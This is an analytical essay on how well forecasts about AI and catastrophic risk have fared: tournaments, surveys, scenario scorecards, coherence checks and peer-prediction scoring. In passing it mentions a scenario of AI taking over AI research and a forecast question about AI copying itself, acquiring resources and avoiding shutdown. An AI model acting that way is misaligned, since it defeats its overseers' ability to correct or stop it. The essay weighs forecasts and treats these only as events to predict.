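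Long time horizons are the hardest obstacle, though the 25-year proliferation forecasts separated future nuclear powers from other countries too well to have had no predictive value. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* therefore goes too far when it argues that long-range tournament forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions because so many intermediate events could change the answer. But the proliferation forecasts concerned about 22 identifiable candidates and a kind of event that had happened before.

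Tetlock's 1997 participants also answered a question much closer to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts' average | Non-experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts have better scores than the non-experts so far. But this is only one outcome, and 25 years without nuclear use favours the experts' average forecast over the non-experts' by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts' Brier score would have been worse than the non-experts', at 0.85 against 0.73.

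The experts' record on proliferation is stronger evidence of skill, but it doesn't help a reader estimate the risk of nuclear war over a century. The two groups gave almost the same 50- and 100-year forecasts, so trusting one group over the other would barely change the reader's estimate.

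## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

It hardly mattered whether experts or non-experts made Tetlock's long-range nuclear forecasts, but it matters a great deal for forecasts about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts gave AI-caused human extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. Some of that tournament's short-run questions have now resolved, as have nearly all the questions in a 2025 survey, and a standing panel of experts has produced its first results.

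### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. One group, either the experts or the superforecasters, had 80 members and the other had 89, but accounts differ on which was larger. About 500 people applied, and analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute judged who counted as an expert from publications and work history. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes the experts as a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. The sample was unusual in its ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a figure quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

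Participants worked through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Both could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised again.

Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. A bonus paid in 2100 would come too late to motivate participants, so on the long-run questions they stated their own beliefs without payment, then earned money for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. The table shows participants' own beliefs. A catastrophe here means the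 death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

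The two groups agreed on the last row, where geological and astronomical records supply a base rate. This suggests that the experts did not inflate every small probability.

Experts and superforecasters also made fairly similar forecasts about what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. For an AI that has written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences of AI. Experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

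About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the risk estimates, because everyone had forecast independently at the start. Karger thought some of the debate was excellent and compared other exchanges to "two 10-year-olds arguing". One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for a reply that their memory of the reasoning behind it had faded.

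### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than picking the right group. The median gained about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to roughly the 57th.

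Climate technology shows why individual forecasters still did worse than predictions of no change. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million, so a forecast of almost no progress would have been close.

Expecting slow change made forecasts about AI less accurate. All four AI results described earlier exceeded most participants' expectations, and their forecasts of spending also look too low. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Experts expected that cost to grow by at most about 20% a year afterward, a rate at which it would have reached $1 billion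 around 2040. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, treats the billion-dollar training run as having already happened.

### What a near-zero correlation rules out

The correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 was close to zero for every risk that the institute examined.

Luck in the accuracy scores could hide a real relationship, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. The expected result is

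observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of risk views).

If accuracy has a reliability of 0.3 and risk views are measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27. The institute's summary gives no reliability figure, but the Good Judgment Project offers a rough guide, since the correlation between forecasters' scores on two similar records equals the reliability of those scores. The last column of the table gives the largest true correlation compatible, at the 95% level, with an observed correlation of exactly zero among 169 people.

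| Independent questions | Reliability | A true 0.5 appears as | Largest true correlation compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Attenuation alone is not enough to explain the null result. With a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would have produced a statistically significant result about 95% of the time. On these assumptions, the data rule out a strong link in either direction, but not a modest one.

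The assumptions are generous, though. Many participants may have answered only some of the 38 questions, which would make their scores less reliable. People's stated views on risk are also noisy. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has measured by how much.

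A more serious difficulty is that the calculation treats each person's luck as independent, when everyone faced the same outcomes. Suppose people who worry about AI also expect faster technological change in general. In a world where technology moves quickly, their luck is good, and in a slow world it is bad. If luck correlates with worry at 0.3 in the fast world and −0.3 in the slow one, and reliability is again 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as

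0.5 × √0.3 ± 0.3 × √0.7,

which is either 0.52 or 0.02. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would all live in the same world. In the tournament, AI moved faster than expected and climate technology moved more slowly, so the two kinds of luck may have partly cancelled.

This particular distortion is less likely because Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But people who give similar short-range forecasts get similar scores whatever happens. Even perfectly reliable scores would therefore help little in judging which side is right about 2100, because the two sides disagree mainly about consequences, which the resolved AI questions did not test. The null result is good evidence that neither camp consists mostly of poor forecasters, but it is not evidence that the truth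 lies halfway between them.

One reader of the institute's announcement countered that some of the forecasters with the best records in Astral Codex Ten's contests, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and that many of these forecasters belong to the same community.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

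The AI Digest survey drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were quite unlike the tournament's superforecasters. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The table gives the median forecasts reported by Epoch AI, and how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

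| Question | Latest value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
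| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3's score was announced, and about 10% above it among people who answered afterwards.

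Of the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had expected companies to hide high scores on it for fear of scrutiny. On RE-Bench, a few forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

Revenue was the largest miss, but part of the error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

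Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the survey despite forecasting revenue of only $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes being too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue. A forecaster can make a large error and still rank high in a contest like this if most rivals make the same error.

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score of the three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of that score comes from the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where respondents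 doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. Forecasters in the biological-risk study described earlier also underestimated AI's score on a virology test.

Averaged across the seven numeric questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But only about 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The OSWorld figure may also be based on an earlier recorded result of 66.3%. More importantly, all 111 revenue intervals were scored against the same outcome. Even if the seven outcomes were independent, the 95% range around 77% would run from about 67% to 87%, so the results are consistent with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence.

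Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, averaging 0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The test treats people as the sample, so it accounts for how other respondents from the two groups might have scored on the same five benchmarks, but not for how the groups would compare on five new ones.

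Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, because respondents were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, their median date. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial point of disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects human-level AI soon, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.

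The same post reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but they cover only staff who agreed to be named. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

### The expert panel's first results

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but two forecasts about 2026 have already resolved or nearly resolved.

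One of the questions about 2040 concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematical problems. People had solved only one of them when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

A "yes" favours an expert who said 81% over one who said 30% by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. The date of a solution would be more informative, but the experts were not asked to predict one. If each expert thought the chance was the same every year, a forecast of 60% by 2040 implies about a 7% chance of a solution in the first 15 months. A forecast of 81% implies 12% and a forecast of 30% implies 3%, so a solution in that period favours the more confident expert by more than 4 to 1. Experts who expected AI to become much more capable in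 the 2030s would have given an early solution an even lower probability.

Early results also give a biased picture of the panel. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. If a perfectly calibrated panel gave 60% to each of ten such events, it should expect fewer than one to have happened after 15 months. Someone who looked only at resolved questions would see only "yes" outcomes and conclude that the panel always underestimates AI.

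The same bias affects questions about record scores, which can only rise. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to two solved problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models had previously solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones.

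By May 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete had also nearly reached the level that experts forecast for the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

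That survey, published in June 2026, repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their forecasts by no more than a point. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. Assuming a majority of the panel eventually agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

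### Scenarios and scorecards without probabilities

Some of the best-known AI forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can apply a scoring rule to them. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. Revenue was an exception and was higher than the scenario predicted.

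The project deserves credit for publishing figures that others could check. But the 65% figure is an average of measures that tend to move together, and the people who wrote the scenario also graded it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates that, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the move to superintelligence would now run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, put the full automation of coding at 2029, and Lifland put it in the early 2030s. It is hard to say what this slower pace refutes, because a single story cannot show how much probability its authors gave to a delay of this size.

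The grade given to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, depends heavily on the grader. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It lists the claim that freely available models would fall far behind as the clearest miss. *How did Leopold do* instead picks AI revenue, because the essay predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not bad, and the grader softened the wording. If the essay had given a probability distribution for revenue, graders could have calculated the size of the penalty from the forecast instead of arguing about it afterwards.

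The State of AI Report has the longest record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

Whether 48% is good depends on how likely each prediction seemed beforehand, and the report gave no probabilities. If the forecasters thought each prediction had an even chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated. If they thought each was 80% likely, they should have had about 55 hits and were badly overconfident. If informed readers would have given each one a 20% chance, about 14 hits would have been normal and 33 shows foresight. The forecasters' statement that most of their predictions concern unlikely events favours the last reading, but they made it after the fact.

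With half credit for partial hits, predictions about companies' products and behaviour did best, at 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics did worst, at 38%, though these last two categories contain only four predictions each. The most recent year was the weakest, with two full hits out of ten. If the underlying hit rate had not changed, a year that bad would occur about 6% of the time, so it may be bad luck.

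The report's account of its misses is more useful than the rate. Many of them had the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and that happened by 2022. Its prediction of a billion-dollar training run was also a miss when it was graded. Yes/no grading gives the same score to a prediction that comes true a month late and one that never comes true, whereas a distribution over dates would earn partial credit for being close. The report now invites readers to vote on its open predictions. If it recorded those votes as probabilities before the outcomes were known, they would supply the missing baseline.

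### Which errors recur

Several of these records contain the same kinds of error. The table groups the main ones by a plausible shared cause.

| Shared cause | Forecasts affected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Language models improved quickly from 2022 to 2024 | Three benchmarks and training costs in the 2022 tournament | Too low |
| Models learned to reason at length from late 2024 | Olympiad gold, early FrontierMath forecasts, virology test, OpenAI's biological rating | Too low |
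| Customers took up AI quickly in 2025 | AI company revenue | Too low |
| Models became better at hard programming problems in late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | Too low |
| The public reacted slowly | Concern about technology in 2025 | Too high |
| Climate technology progressed slowly | Hydrogen prices and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament | Too optimistic |

More than a dozen questions have resolved, but they contain only about six separate surprises. In four of these, AI advanced or spread faster than forecasters expected. If those four were independent and forecasters had no bias, all four forecasts would miss in the same direction one time in eight. But they aren't fully independent, because the same model improvements probably raised programming scores and helped sell subscriptions.

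The direction of error also varies with the forecaster. Tournament participants in 2022 underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest respondents, who were more excited about AI, were about right on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted too much progress on most measures. Every set of forecasts that covered 2025 revenue was too low. In the novices' laboratory trial described earlier, forecasters expected too much of AI. Continuing to adjust superforecasters' predictions for caution is also risky, now that their dates are sometimes earlier than the experts'.

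Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, argues that such agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the same news about language models influenced all of these methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The RAND analysis also acknowledges that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

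The AI Digest's 2026 survey will soon add more results. It closed in January, and its questions on benchmarks, revenue, help for AI researchers and public opinion resolve at the end of December. Respondents could read about the 2025 revenue miss before they answered, so the results will show whether they corrected for it or overcorrected. Cotra forecasts that the three companies' annualised revenue will be $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

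## Judging forecasts that have not resolved

The AI Digest's 2026 questions resolve within weeks, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 may stay open for decades. In the meantime, a reader can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, compare them with other people's, look for earlier events that would change the forecaster's mind, or test the forecaster's general ability. These are all easier to measure than accuracy, but each can make a less accurate forecaster look better than a more accurate one.

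### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a Democratic win and 60% to a Republican win in an election that one of the two parties must win. A forecaster willing to bet at those odds will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. An opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 whoever wins, and keep 20 cents.

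Forecasts for different dates must also be consistent. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 3% chance by 2040 and a 2% chance by 2050. An opponent can sell them a ticket for 3 cents that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens by 2040, and buy a ticket from them for 2 cents that pays $1 if it happens by 2050. If it happens by 2040, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it happens later but by 2050, only the opponent's ticket pays. The opponent gains at least 1 cent in every case.

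A forecaster's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to the overall forecast. Suppose someone gives a warning sign a 30% chance of appearing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall risk must then be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

The same rule limits how much people can expect to change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing it is above 1%. One sceptic in the project saw about an even chance of changing his or her forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it should already be ten times higher.

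A group's median forecasts can break the rule even if every member's forecasts follow it. On one question in the project, the concerned group's overall median risk started at 25%, but their median was 20% if the answer was "yes" and 12% if it was "no". The three medians came from different people.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence by the profit an opponent could guarantee. The opponent replaces the forecaster's probabilities with coherent ones and earns whatever this adds to the log score. For the forecaster who said 60% for both parties, the best replacement is 50% each. The opponent loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 on the party that wins and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the party that loses, for a certain profit of 0.04. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite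 probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

Answers of 50% and 51% produce a profit of 0.0001, so small slips barely affect the measure. Answers of 50% and 60% produce 0.01, which the study counts as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%.

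The study tested language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Of the questions, 242 came from Metaculus and Manifold, and a program generated 1,000 from news articles. Another program combined the questions into logically related sets. The table shows the correlation, across forecasters, between guaranteed profit and Brier score. A positive figure means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

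| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | Conditional forecasts average to P(A) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may work best because it is hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

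Some of the correlation arises because better models do better on most tests. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those of the combined coherence score. A second measure of incoherence, based on how many standard deviations the answers were from coherent ones, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. These figures come from a small set of models that differed greatly in ability, and they may not hold when comparing two skilled people.

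Paleka and colleagues found that making a forecaster more coherent did not reliably make it more accurate. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably so on other checks. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its opposite 40%, which implies 60% for the event. The adjustment moves the forecast to between 60% and 90%, which makes it worse if 90% was right.

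Coherence checks can therefore expose careless forecasters, but they can't settle the main dispute about AI risk, because a forecaster can give an estimate of either 0.12% or 20% without breaking any rule of probability.

### Paying people to predict each other

Comparing forecasts with other people's makes it possible to pay for effort on questions that will never resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into two teams and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median. If f is the person's forecast and m is that median, the payment is

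A − B(f − m)²,

where A and B are positive constants. The forecast with the best expected payment is the person's expectation of m. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards honesty only if forecasters expect the other team's median to match their own best estimate.

The paper's model meets this condition by assuming that everyone receives independent, unbiased evidence and has no other opinion to start with. Each person's own evidence is then the best guide both to the truth and to what others will say. Forecasters may also care about being right for its own sake. If a is the weight they give to the truth and b the weight they give to the prize, their best report is

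(a × own estimate + b × expected median) / (a + b).

Suppose someone believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, expects the other team to say 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. They will report (20% + 3 × 2%)/4 = 6.5%.

The payment can also reward laziness. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same answer. Answering zero takes no effort, reaching 100 million takes a quick search, and reaching 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three expect each other to say zero, none of them gains by working harder. But if everyone knows that one of them always works hard, the others have to work hard too to win the prize.

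That solution assumes that everyone who works hard on a question will reach the same answer, which hasn't happened for AI risk. The 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters studied the same questions for months, but their median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe were 12% and 2%. The choice of panel therefore determines whether someone who says 12% scores better than someone who says 2%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and zero if they are scored against the superforecasters' median, and the reverse if they are scored against the experts'.

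### What the experiment tested

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, another competed for prizes based on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw that ignored accuracy. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the prize-draw group's average. Lower is better.

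| Group | Error of central forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than the prize draw (p = 0.001). On all five percentiles, scoring on outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03), but that comparison is hard to interpret. The measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the result, so people can score better by bunching their percentiles together, even if they are uncertain.

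The experiment shows that rewarding people for predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate them just as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so they had a reason to predict the outcome correctly. If the question could never be resolved, the panel would also be paid for agreement, and no outcome would reveal a shared mistake.

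A second study shows how such a mistake can go unpunished. In summer 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies would save, from mask mandates to a vaccine prize. The teams' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83, which Karger and colleagues treat as encouraging. But the forecasters' combined median for COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. A participant who had predicted the true figure would have earned less than one who made the same error as the others.

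Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. On average, they estimated the difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%.

### Proxy scores and minority views

A related method, proxy scoring, uses a crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, consider it as a way to evaluate forecasters while questions are still open. In the Brier version, a forecaster who gives a probability of p when the crowd gives c scores (p − c)².

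If the crowd is right on average and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's, the expected proxy score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the true probability, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The proxy then ranks forecasters correctly, without the random variation that yes/no outcomes add. If the crowd is biased, people who share its bias get better proxy scores, and their advantage becomes clearer as questions are added.

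Other forms of peer prediction are designed to protect minority views. In choice-matching, a method that Karger and colleagues describe, people choose an answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. Each person's score depends partly on the predictions of those who chose the same answer. People who believe an unpopular answer can expect the best predictions from others who believe it, because they share the same expectations about how everyone will answer. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy even for people who disagree with the majority, though a whole group's honest answers can still be wrong.

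*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using people's predictions of each other's judgments to assess more than probabilities, such as which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking. These uses are probably safer than estimating probabilities, because a poorly chosen question wastes time but doesn't give a false estimate of risk.

### How far a question could move a belief

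Questions that resolve soon could reveal more, provided they bear on the long-run disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues spent April and May 2023 looking for such questions with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. Moderators ran about 35 calls between members of opposing sides, and the project produced about 250 ideas for questions.

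To measure how useful a question would be, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its value of information. This is the improvement in log score that a person expects on the long-run question from learning the answer to the short-run one. If R is the person's current estimate of the risk, and D(x, R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log loss from saying R when the probability is x, then

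value = P(yes) × D(P(risk | yes), R) + P(no) × D(P(risk | no), R).

In an example from the project, Alice estimates a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

1. A "yes" would move her up by 8 points and a "no" down by 4.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, as coherence requires.
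2. The expected size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points.
3. The two divergences are 0.0184 and 0.0062, so the value is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0062 = 0.0104.
4. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500, so this question provides about 2% of the maximum.

This was about as good as the concerned group's best questions. But a question can inform one person without settling a dispute. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would bring their estimates close together. It wouldn't do so if they expected the same events but disagreed about what those events meant for the risk.

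### What would change each side's mind

The project's participants disagreed about how likely many events were and about what those events would mean for the risk. The table gives each group's median answers to four of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline.

| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
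| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The METR question was among the best for narrowing the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to do so by only about one percentage point. A "yes" would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten, but sceptics thought a "yes" so unlikely that they expected to learn little from the question.

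Each group's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. This makes sense if people trust their peers to notice important evidence. But such a question has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. A group can stay confident because each member is waiting for the others to change their minds.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Good forecasts on these questions would therefore be little reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophe.

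Part of the difficulty is that the groups disagree about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics can learn little about the 25th century from events before 2030.

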